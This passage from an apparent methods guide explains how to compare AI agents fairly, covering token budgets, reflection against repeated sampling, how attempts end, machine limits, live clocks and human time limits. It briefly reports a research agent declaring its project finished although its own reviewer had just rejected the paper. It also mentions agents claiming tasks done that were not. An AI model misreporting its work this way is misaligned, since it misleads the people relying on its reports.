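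A budget can also cover a whole set of tasks. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Under one policy, the model retries each problem until it succeeds. Under another, it attempts a problem once, moves it to the back of the queue if the attempt fails, and goes on to the next. The researchers prove that the second policy solves more problems on average when attempts are independent and problems differ in difficulty.

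This is because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose a model passes half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its chance of passing a new problem is 45%. After one failure, the probability that the problem is a hard one is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the chance that the next attempt passes falls to 23%. Both arms therefore need the same rule for when to move on to a new problem. But the proof doesn't cover an agent that remembers lessons from earlier attempts, since its attempts aren't independent.

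### Correcting the invented example

Suppose the developer lets the baseline check and redo its work until it too averages 150,000 tokens per attempt. It now passes 112 tasks instead of 102. Let S₁(b) be the number of tasks that the agent with memory passes when it spends b thousand tokens per attempt, and S₀(b) the number that the baseline passes. Then

S₁(150) − S₀(100) = [S₁(150) − S₀(150)] + [S₀(150) − S₀(100)]

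118 − 102 = (118 − 112) + (112 − 102) = 6 + 10.

So 10 of the 16 extra passes came from spending, which reduces the difference from 8 percentage points to 3. The remaining 6 passes may still be due to chance or to having notes of any kind in the prompt.

The memory is still a reasonable use of tokens after the correction. Raising the average from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens per task uses 10 million more tokens over the 200 tasks. With those tokens, the baseline gets 10 more passes, at a million tokens each, and the agent with memory gets 16 more, at 625,000 each. The developer could also hold the memory arm to 100,000 tokens per task to see whether memory helps someone who can't use more, and the result might be different.

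### Reflection against repeated sampling

Researchers have studied this correction most closely for *reflection*, in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. They usually compare it with *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times and the software takes the most common answer.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with debate and Reflexion, mostly using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used 20 separate answers. Debate used six copies of the model that read one another's answers over three rounds, for 18 queries. Reflexion used up to ten tries with a reflection between each, for up to 19 queries. Self-consistency usually performed best, but on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, it did about as well as the others.

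They explain the result with a simple model in which each answer is right with probability p. If p is 0.6, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If p is 0.4 and the wrong answers all agree, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Under these assumptions, voting helps only when the model is right more often than wrong. In debates, the answers became less varied from round to round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the copies led one another to the same mistakes.

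One exception was Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions and judges which to pursue. With GPT-4, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin on a number puzzle, but only when given a large budget. It did worse than self-consistency with GPT-3.5.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison in July 2026 because the earlier study had used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals. He tested the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on 150 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (MATH-500). He tried seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest.

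Instead of a common cap, Mirzaei compared each method with sampling at the method's own measured cost. The model first wrote 16 independent answers to each question. By repeatedly drawing N of them and taking the majority vote, he obtained the accuracy A_N and average cost C_N, in output tokens, for eight values of N from 1 to 16. For a method with cost c between C_N and C_M, where M is the next value after N, the sampling accuracy at equal cost is

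A(c) = A_N + (A_M − A_N) × (c − C_N)/(C_M − C_N).

The true curve flattens as N grows, so this straight line runs slightly below it and favours the method under test. For the intervals, Mirzaei resampled the 150 questions 10,000 times, keeping the method's and the baseline's results on each question together. These are the results for the largest model on competition problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Output tokens | Sampling at equal cost | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
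|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 66.7% | 543 | 67.9% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.7) |
| Self-Refine: three rounds of criticism and rewriting | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Reflexion, forced to retry three times | 63.3% | 3,206 | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |
| Eight answers, from which the model picks one | 71.3% | 4,335 | 73.7% | −2.4 (−6.2 to 1.2) |

Self-Refine used nearly five times as many tokens as a single answer and was no more accurate. After a correction for testing several methods in each setting, no method was reliably better than sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and ten comparisons showed a method doing reliably worse. Only two of those ten remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36. But methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own answers did worse than sampling in all 18 of their comparisons.

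Mirzaei also tested judgement by itself, comparing the model's pick of the best of eight answers with a software vote count over the same eight. Vote counting scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher with the two smaller models. With the largest, it scored 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The gap shrank mostly because the largest model agreed with the vote more often. When they disagreed and one was right, the model was right in only 20% of cases on school problems and 33% on competition problems.

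The original form of Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never reflected, and the method did quite well for the resources it used because the model answered only once. The manipulation check therefore failed, which Mirzaei discovered only because he had counted the retries.

His results cover small models and maths problems with checkable answers. With 150 questions, the experiment can usually detect differences of about five or six points or more. He ran each method that involves randomness once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. His token count leaves out input tokens, but adding them where he could made having the model pick an answer look worse, because it has to reread all eight answers. Voting isn't available for tasks such as writing a letter, where no two results are the same, and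 reflection might do better there.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite result for larger models. It compares independent answers with a sequence in which each answer builds on the previous ones. The sequence did better in 43 of 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of answers. With six answers, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on the AIME 2025 competition using the sequence and 30.0% using independent answers.

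Such a large gap is hard to attribute to chance, although the result tables have no intervals and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The cap of 4,096 tokens per answer is a more serious concern. The model could not continue an independent answer that reached the cap, but in a sequence it could pick up unfinished work at the next step. The token count also covers only what the model wrote. If all six answers were full length and stayed in the prompt, the model would also have read about 61,000 tokens of its own earlier work during the sequence. A comparison with longer independent answers would help show how much of the gain came from revision.

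The evidence for revision is clearer when the agent learns something new between attempts. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after every failed attempt. On 28 specialist reasoning tasks, up to five independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while up to five attempts with feedback solved 50%. On other tasks too, feedback often raised the success rate for the same cost. But some of the feedback came from critics that could see the grading criteria, so these gains aren't evidence that a model can improve by itself.

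Yang and colleagues found that self-review made agents acting in apps perform worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished 78 of 160 tasks without self-review, but only 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps. The average cost rose from $0.020 to $0.030.

Reflecting only some of the time may also be worthwhile. In *Reflection Is Not Always Worth It*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained shopping-recommendation agents that used a language model to adjust their settings for each user. Reflecting on the 60% of users whose rankings looked easiest to change took 34% fewer calls than reflecting on everyone. The agent put the right item in its top ten for 91 of 800 test cases, compared with 89 for full reflection and 82 for reflection on a random 60%. The first two results are practically equal, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in calls than for any gain in accuracy. The study had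 no sampling arm, so we don't know whether reflection was a good use of the remaining calls.

### How an attempt ends

A workable set of endings, each with a scoring rule fixed in advance, is:

| Ending | What the log has to show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the checking program found the goal met and stopped the attempt | pass |
| Agent submits | the agent declared the task finished | grade the final state |
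| Cap reached | a budget ran out | grade the final state |
| No progress | for example, five identical failed calls in a row | grade the final state |
| Infrastructure failure | a fault that the agent didn't cause | rerun from the same starting state |

Attempts halted for safety keep their separate label. Ending an attempt once the agent succeeds is reasonable only if the rule applies to both arms, because it prevents an agent from continuing and spoiling correct work.

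Grading the final state means ignoring what the agent claims. A guide by Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yang and colleagues also grade the final state when an agent runs out of budget, so an agent that has done the job but not yet submitted it still passes. An experimenter who thinks users need a clear finish could count those attempts as failures.

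How a test handles missing submissions can change which method scores higher. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, five models answering once solved 419 of 500 problems. When each model wrote three programs and then named the best, the total fell to 376, because the rule counted an attempt as a failure if the model didn't return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437 at no extra cost, which moved the method from 8.6 percentage points below answering once to 3.6 points above it.

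A cap biases the comparison when it stops many more attempts in one arm than in the other. Suppose a cap of 200,000 tokens stops 30 of the memory arm's attempts and 4 of the baseline's, and half of the stopped attempts in each arm would otherwise have passed. The memory arm would drop from 118 passes to 103 and the baseline from 102 to 100, so the lead would shrink from 16 to 3. A lead of 3 is the right result for someone who has to work within this cap, but it understates what memory contributes. The experimenter should report how many attempts the cap stopped in each arm and repeat the comparison with a higher cap.

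Mirzaei's study limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. Methods that relied on one answer lost 10% or more of their answers on some competition problems, while those that combined several lost well under 1%. When he repeated the analysis on only the questions that every method had finished, picking from eight answers with the largest model went from 2.4 points below sampling to 2.7 points above it. Neither figure is clearly right, because the questions he dropped were longer and harder than the rest.

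A no-progress rule saves money by ending attempts in which the agent is stuck. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and that they do so more when the prompt contains the exact call. A memory that stores failed calls word for word could therefore trigger the rule more often. Before adopting a rule, the experimenter can let some pilot attempts run past the point where it would have stopped them and count how many recover.

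Attempts that fail because of infrastructure problems should be rerun, with the same maximum number of reruns in both arms. Yang and colleagues repeated requests that failed for technical reasons but never retried a model's wrong answer. Leaving out failed attempts is risky because they may not be typical. In an early version of Mirzaei's experiment, 151 requests failed because eight long solutions didn't fit into one prompt. The remaining questions were much easier. On one benchmark, the smallest model's single answers were right 67.9% of the time on the 78 remaining questions, compared with 47.3% on all 150.

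Large companies have this trouble too. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, infrastructure problems kept OpenAI from running 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Counting those 23 as passes would give a score 4.6 percentage points higher than counting them as fails.

### Limits set by the machine

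Coding agents install software and run programs, so the machine's limits affect what they can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of processor power and RAM. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

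| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | reference |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. It made little difference to the success rate because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was also solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of standard packages. Under a tight limit, this used up the RAM before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

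The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the RAM raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model answered more slowly when many people were using it, but didn't measure this. Running the two arms at the same time would keep such variation from favouring one of them.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing the agent a set amount of resources for each task and shutting it down only at a higher limit. If the two amounts are equal, a brief spike in RAM use ends the attempt. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so wide that it raises the success rate. On Terminal-Bench, an upper limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. An agent that exceeds the upper limit through its own choices has reached a cap, so its attempt shouldn't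 be rerun.

Identical machine limits can constrain one arm more than the other. If the memory store runs on the same machine as the agent's programs, it uses RAM that the baseline has free. The developer can run the store elsewhere, or raise the limit by the amount the store uses, and then check that both arms reach the limit about equally often. Anthropic advises scepticism about score differences below 3 points unless the setups have been documented and matched. The corrected gain from the invented memory is exactly 3 points, which is right at that threshold.

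## Comparing agents that run at human speed with accelerated ones

Two agents can take very different amounts of time to use the same token budget. An *accelerated agent* carries out the same decision steps as a person or a reference agent, but in less clock time. Speed easily becomes a confound because most attributes take time to run. An agent with a memory has to search it, and an agent with a planning step acts later than one without. This delay does no harm if the test environment waits for the agent, but if the environment keeps changing, the delay can hurt performance more than the attribute helps.

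### What people mean by speed

People call an agent fast if it does the same steps in less time, does more steps in the same time, or works as several copies at once. Suppose a reference agent needs 60 steps and an hour to repair a program. An agent that is ten times faster makes the same repair in six minutes. If it keeps working for the whole hour, it can take 600 steps and may find a better repair, but it uses ten times as much computation. Ten copies of the reference agent also take 600 steps in an hour, but unless they share their work, no copy can build on more than 60 steps in a row, and someone has to choose among ten repairs.

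Extra copies are little help when an agent has to react quickly. If a model needs 19 seconds to answer, ten copies started two seconds apart would produce an answer about every two seconds, but each answer would respond to a situation that was 19 seconds old.

To isolate acceleration, an experimenter has to keep the steps the same and change only how long they take. If a fast agent and a slow agent each get an hour, the fast one can take more steps, so the comparison measures the combined effect of acceleration and the extra steps.

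### Four ways to measure time

An experimenter can measure an attempt in clock time, in events in the world (such as the frames of a game), in computation, or in the time that a skilled person would need for the task. Holding one of these equal usually leaves the others unequal:

| Held equal | What the comparison reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | what each agent achieves by the same deadline | how much more computation the faster agent used |
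| Events in the world | how well each agent decides, given the same number of chances to act | whether it could have decided in time |
| Computation | which agent makes better use of the same computation | delays from tools, networks and slow machines |
| Skilled person's time | how success changes as tasks get longer for a person | how long the agent itself took |

METR's time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol refers to how long tasks take a skilled person, so it would be the same whether Sol itself needed ten minutes or two days.

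Experiments can also measure time by computation instead of seconds. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested agents in three simple games that advanced one step each time the model produced a fixed number of tokens. A model's writing time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so this method imitates a live game without depending on the computer's speed. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. A design in which one model planned while another chose each move fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 with the same cut. Running two models at once also gave that design more computation per step, which may explain part of its advantage.

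A token clock suits comparisons between versions of one agent. Wen and colleagues warn that it may be unfair for comparing different models, partly because the models divide text into tokens differently.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) kept the computation per frame equal. Their agents play games such as Pac-Man and Snake by searching through possible future moves. An agent can plan for one to four frames before its chosen move takes effect, and a quick policy supplies moves in the meantime. The search always runs 32 simulations per frame, so an agent that plans for four frames runs 128 simulations, the same number as an agent that makes four one-frame decisions. Any difference in their scores therefore comes from when they use the computation.

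### Paused worlds and live clocks

A test environment can wait while the agent decides (a *paused world*) or keep changing (a *live clock*). *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) sets out both as short programs. In a paused world, the program shows the agent the current state, waits as long as necessary for an action, and then updates the world. On a live clock, the program waits for a fixed interval and then updates the world, even if the agent hasn't chosen an action. If the interval is long enough, the agent always finishes in time and the two programs do the same thing.

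If a simulator normally waits for the agent, the experimenter can still charge the agent for its thinking. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, used the rule

F = ⌈t × f⌉,

where t is the decision time in seconds, f is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. After each decision, the simulator advances by F frames before the action takes effect. At 30 frames per second, a decision that takes 2.54 seconds costs 77 frames.

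Their agents rescued objects from simulated fires, floods and winds. In the fire scenes, they saved these shares of the objects' total value:

| Agent | Average decision time, all scenes | Simulator waits | Thinking time charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.00 seconds | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 seconds | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 seconds | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 seconds | 0.77 | 0.10 |

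Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score when the simulator waited, but did much worse than the fixed rules once its thinking took time.

In this set-up, the agent stands still while it thinks. In many live games the last action continues instead, so a character that was running keeps running, perhaps into an enemy. The experimenter has to choose one of these defaults and use it in both arms, because it determines how much a slow decision harms the agent's performance.

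An agent can also face time pressure when its environment doesn't change while it decides. In Muppidi and colleagues' versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board stays the same while the player's clock runs down, as in speed chess. A slow decision leaves less time for later moves but never makes the current move out of date. An attribute that adds a second to every decision might therefore be harmless in these games but ruin an agent's play in Pac-Man.

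A poor score on a live clock may reflect an agent's training as well as its speed. Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake in paused worlds. When they tested it on a token clock and shortened the interval from 400 tokens to 50, it lost at least 97% of its reward. Training on live-clock games raised its score on the familiar Snake tasks from 0.02 to 0.55 at 50 tokens, although the model wrote no faster. An experimenter who trains both arms must therefore use the same clock for both.

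### The same games, live and paused

An experimenter who has no faster version of an agent can slow the agent's environment instead. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) did this in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* with 100 small games written by AI agents. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys that keep moving. The agents being tested saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. Each game could run live, slowed or paused. At a 64-fold slowdown, a game advances one second for every 64 seconds of real time, which has roughly the same effect as making the agent 64 times faster.

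Pausing raised the pass rate of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, from 6.0% to 29.8% across five levels of difficulty. For GPT-6 Astra, Aggarwal and Welleck used only the hardest level and compared low reasoning effort with "xHigh", the highest setting they tested:

| Speed of the games | Low effort | xHigh effort | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| 64-fold slowdown | 42% | 57% | 15 |
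| Paused | 58% | 75% | 17 |

Extra reasoning gained one game in 100 on the live clock and 15 at the 64-fold slowdown.

Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that the best models fail these games in real time mainly because they respond slowly. The results with xHigh effort are good evidence for this, rising steadily from 9% live to 17% at a 4-fold slowdown, 48% at 16-fold and 57% at 64-fold. The further rise to 75% when the game was paused is harder to interpret because pausing also changed what the agent saw. It received three to six frames covering a fraction of a second in a paused game, but a single screenshot in a live or slowed one, and several frames may make motion easier to see.

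The time limits also differed for the runs with xHigh effort. Paused attempts had one hour each, while attempts at the 64-fold slowdown had six hours each, which is less than six minutes of game time. Attempts that ran out of time counted as failures, so this difference could have lowered the 57%.

The extra frames might also explain a result for Luna. Aggarwal and Welleck made a second version of each game that doesn't require quick action. In the versions that still required the player to interpret change over time, pausing raised Luna's pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. They infer that the model struggles to reason about changing scenes even when it doesn't need to act quickly. They could test whether the extra frames caused the improvement by giving the agent the same number of frames in both modes.

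*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *RealtimeBench*, a test with 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Agents read a text description of the game, so the test doesn't involve vision. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six kinds of game when the games were paused. When the games ran in real time, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

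Responding quickly is not enough to score well. The model GLiClass responded in 0.40 seconds and scored 4.42, while StartLux 27B took twice as long and had the highest score, 16.62. Jev did no worse live than paused in the game Bird, perhaps because an agent can schedule its flaps in advance. The timing information in the agents' prompts changed along with the speed of the game, which weakens the comparison.

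Pan and colleagues distinguish *response latency*, the time from the agent's observation to its response, from *action age*, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn. The snake had moved by then, and the turn killed it. If the model had seen the board just after a move, answering in 700 milliseconds would still have been too late, but answering in 650 might have saved the snake. A small difference in latency between two arms can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on when the game accepts actions.

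### Separating late decisions from bad ones

A model that does badly on a live clock may decide too late or make bad decisions. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in a shooting game based on Doom. A scripted teacher aimed with exact coordinates, and a small neural network learned to imitate it from short text descriptions. The network usually needed about 2 milliseconds per decision. The control arm, like a sham treatment, reproduced the network's delay without using its decisions. The teacher sent each request to the network's server, waited for the answer, discarded it and acted on its own decision.

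| Arm | Shots that hit |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.5% |
| Teacher that waits for the network's answer and discards it | 86.8% |
| Network | 80.0% |

The gap between the teacher and the network splits into two parts:

95.5 − 80.0 = (95.5 − 86.8) + (86.8 − 80.0) = 8.7 + 6.8 = 15.5 points.

The agent loses 8.7 points from waiting and 6.8 points from poorer decisions. If waiting is the larger problem, a faster server should help more than retraining the network. Otherwise, retraining should help more.

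The number of points lost by waiting depended heavily on the computer. A later study found that, on the first machine, the waiting teacher and the networks missed between 7.3% and 8.5% of the game's updates. On a second machine that missed fewer than 0.1%, waiting made no measurable difference (−0.1 points), while poorer decisions still lost 5.6 points. Both arms of a live comparison therefore need to run on the same machine, preferably alternating.

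The control was imperfect at first because the waiting teacher and the network missed clearly different shares of updates in two of the first five pairs of runs. Shin and colleagues later applied the same recorded schedule of delays to every arm. Poorer decisions then accounted for a 5.8-point loss, close to the earlier estimates.

These results also show a weakness in counting an agent's decision time in frames. The game updates every 28.6 milliseconds, so the version of the rule that Shin and colleagues tested treated a 2-millisecond decision as no delay. The network hit 98.6% of its shots under that rule, compared with 83.8% on the live clock. The rule should work better for a model that thinks for several seconds, since a few missed updates would add little to its delay.

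A hard deadline, by contrast, can erase the advantage of a better policy. In a simulated factory, each part on a conveyor reached a gate 400 milliseconds after a camera saw it and passed through unless a decision had arrived. With no added delay, the network's mistakes incurred a penalty 0.84 higher per part than the teacher's, on the simulator's own scale. Once the added delay reached 400 milliseconds, every decision was late and both incurred a penalty of 7.52 per part.

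Running several attempts at once can itself make an agent late. The network was late on 6% to 13% of parts when four conveyor simulations ran together with an added delay of 340 to 370 milliseconds, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% when one simulation ran at a time.

### An attribute that helps only a fast agent

An invented example, separate from the 200-task one, shows how speed can change the sign of an attribute's effect. A developer adds a planning step to an agent, then tests it in a paused world and at two speeds on a live clock:

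| | Without planning | With planning | Effect of planning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused world | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Live clock, slow agent | 20% | 12% | −8 |
| Live clock, fast agent | 55% | 62% | +7 |

Someone who saw only the paused result would add planning to the slow agent and make it worse. In the live results, the effect of planning is +7 points for the accelerated agent and −8 points for the slow one. The average, −0.5 points, describes neither agent. The interaction between speed and planning is 7 − (−8) = 15 points.

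Comparing the slow agent without planning to the fast agent with planning would also be a mistake. The difference is 62 − 20 = 42 points, but 35 of these come from making the agent faster (55 − 20) and only 7 from adding planning to the fast agent (62 − 55). The developer therefore has to test both the slow and fast agents with and without planning. The paused arms show how much planning helps when delay does no harm.

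Shin and colleagues' control can show why planning hurts the slow agent. In an extra arm, the agent makes a plan, waits for it to finish and discards it. Suppose that this arm passes 9% of tasks at the slow speed and 54% at the fast one:

| | Cost of the delay | Value of the plan | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | 9 − 20 = −11 | 12 − 9 = +3 | −8 |
| Fast agent | 54 − 55 = −1 | 62 − 54 = +8 | +7 |

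The plans help at both speeds, so the developer should look for a quicker way to make them. If the plans had made the results worse, faster planning wouldn't have solved the problem.

In published experiments, the effect of some attributes depends on time, though in the clearest cases only the size of the effect changes. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra, at xHigh effort, write and run code. Its pass rate rose 22 points on the live games, from 9% to 31%, and 8 points on the versions that don't require quick action, from 66% to 74%. In the game with the moving keys, Astra wrote a script that found the right key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The order of GPT-6.1-sol and Jev reverses between paused and live games, but these are different models, so reasoning isn't the only difference.

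An agent can also do its slow thinking before a timed task starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games, and write instructions for Jev to follow. On new tasks, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without any calls to the slower model during play. Experiments on planning should therefore specify when it happens, because planning before a task and planning during it can have opposite effects on the same agent.

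### Waiting for tools

Speeding up an agent's thinking doesn't speed up its tools. Let w be the share of the original running time that the agent spends waiting for tools, and let k be the factor by which its thinking gets faster. The whole attempt then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k),

a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose that an attempt takes 100 minutes, of which 40 go to waiting for tools. With 50-fold faster thinking, the other 60 minutes shrink to 1.2, so the attempt takes 41.2 minutes. The overall gain is 100/41.2, or about 2.4-fold. Even instant thinking would make the attempt only 2.5 times faster.

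The share of time spent waiting varies greatly with the work. In the agents that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured, the model itself took 71% to 98% of the running time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took 13% to 48%. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a simulated desktop accounted for over 70% of the time in one application, and running experiments accounted for 90% in another. Even within one group of 144 coding tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the share spent waiting ranged from 0% to 86%, excluding software startup time.

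| Share of original time spent waiting | Overall gain from 50-fold faster thinking |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25-fold |
| 13% | 6.8-fold |
| 40% | 2.4-fold |
| 48% | 2.0-fold |
| 70% | 1.4-fold |
| 90% | 1.1-fold |

"Fifty times faster" doesn't adequately describe an accelerated agent, so the experimenter should report thinking time and waiting time separately for each arm.

Acceleration can also increase the share of each step that an attribute takes up. Suppose an agent thinks for 20 seconds per step and searching its memory adds one second, making the step 5% longer. If the agent thinks 50 times faster, the step takes 0.4 seconds without the search and 1.4 seconds with it, which is three and a half times as long. A memory that barely slowed the original agent could therefore make the accelerated one too slow for a live task. Slowing the world instead of speeding up the agent's thinking wouldn't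 reveal this problem, because it gives the agent more time for its tools as well as for its thinking.

### Time limits for agents and people

Many comparisons of AI agents with people give both sides the same amount of clock time. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared language-model agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The agents did better when both sides had two hours and the experts did better with longer limits, so using a single limit would have made one side look better overall.

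More recent tests show how much agents' scores depend on the time limit. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training other models. Raising the limit from 45 minutes to 180 increased the score of the model Kimi K3 from 0.184 to 0.541 and changed which group of tasks it did best on. The two sets of runs also differed in some other ways. With more time, the agent could test its draft tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, found that Astra led another model, Fable 5.2, by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. It links this lead to Astra's habit of working up to the limit.

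As with token caps, agents given the same time limit may use different amounts of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one research agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper. A human researcher might have spent those hours improving it. On an aircraft-design task in *OWE-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3 worked the same number of hours and got the same score whether it was allowed eight hours or sixteen. The experimenter should report both the time limit and the time each side used.

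Knowing the time limit can change how an agent works from the start. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave an agent prompts that differed only in the time limit and in reminders of the time left. Scores after the same elapsed time varied considerably with the total limit, which suggests that the agent adjusted how much it explored to the time it expected to have. The score two hours into an eight-hour attempt is therefore a poor substitute for the score from a two-hour attempt. The same is probably true of people, so both sides of the comparison need to know the limit before they start.

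Practice is harder to equalise. One of the two researchers behind GYM-ANYTHING-RT played 20 of the hardest live games and solved 9 (45%), in an average of 2.2 minutes. Astra solved 9% of the full set of 100, in an average of 7.2 minutes. The researcher saw each game for the first time, as the models did, but had helped to design the project and may have known what kinds of trick to expect. With only 20 games, the 95% interval for this player's success rate runs from about 26% to 66%. That range is high enough to show a large lead over Astra, but one player's results are weak evidence about people in general.

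A fairer test would use several people who had no part in designing the tasks. Both sides could get the same instructions and practice tasks, then be measured on new ones. The experimenter can't erase a person's years of experience or a model's training, but can record the experience and check whether the test tasks were public before the training ended.

People tire during long sessions, while an agent can start each task from a fresh copy. If everyone does the hardest tasks last, tiredness will make those tasks look even harder for people. Short sessions and a different random order for each person reduce this problem. The experimenter also has to decide whether a limit of, say, eight hours includes breaks such as lunch or counts only working time.

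How people are paid can affect both how fast and how well they work. Someone paid by the hour has little reason to finish early, and someone paid only for successes may abandon a hard task to start an easier one. Payment should therefore reward whatever the score measures, and the agent's instructions should state the same goal. For example, if people earn a bonus for finishing early, the agent's instructions should state that speed counts.

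Working time also needs to be measured the same way for humans and agents. *Buildrix* (2026), a pilot study of building engineering, compared agents with engineers on eight tasks. The engineers averaged 84 points and the agents 78, and the agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks. The agents' times are the running times of their attempts, but the engineers reported their own working time, so misremembering would distort only the engineers' times.

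Whether to equalise speed depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether an agent or a person can finish a job by Friday should let the agent run at its natural speed and include the time people need to review its work, since a fast agent can outpace its reviewers. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent makes better decisions than a person can delay the agent's actions to match human reaction times. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the performance of game-playing agents fell quickly under this restriction, so part of an agent's advantage over people in a fast game may come from faster reactions.

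## Deciding how many runs to make and when to stop collecting data

An unchanged agent can get different scores on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running three models in two harnesses at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in the same harness, so a developer who ran it once before and once after a useless change could have reported a 3-point gain.

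Runs still varied at temperature 0, where a model should choose the most likely token every time. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests produce small differences, which grow as the agent works. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run, the agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

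Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because doing so changes the behaviour being tested.

Scores on single tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports scores from 0.000 to 0.679 in repeated runs from the same starting state. Jarmak describes a configuration that led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. When she ran everything three times, the average lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

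### Tasks, attempts and trained agents

An experimenter can collect more data by adding tasks, repeating attempts at the same tasks, or training more agents from different random seeds. Each reduces a different kind of chance variation, so one can't replace another:

| What the experimenter adds | Chance variation it averages out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | which tasks happened to be in the test | the attribute helps on tasks of this kind |
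| Repeated attempts | luck within each attempt | the attribute helps on these particular tasks |
| New training seeds | luck in training one agent | this way of training tends to produce better agents |

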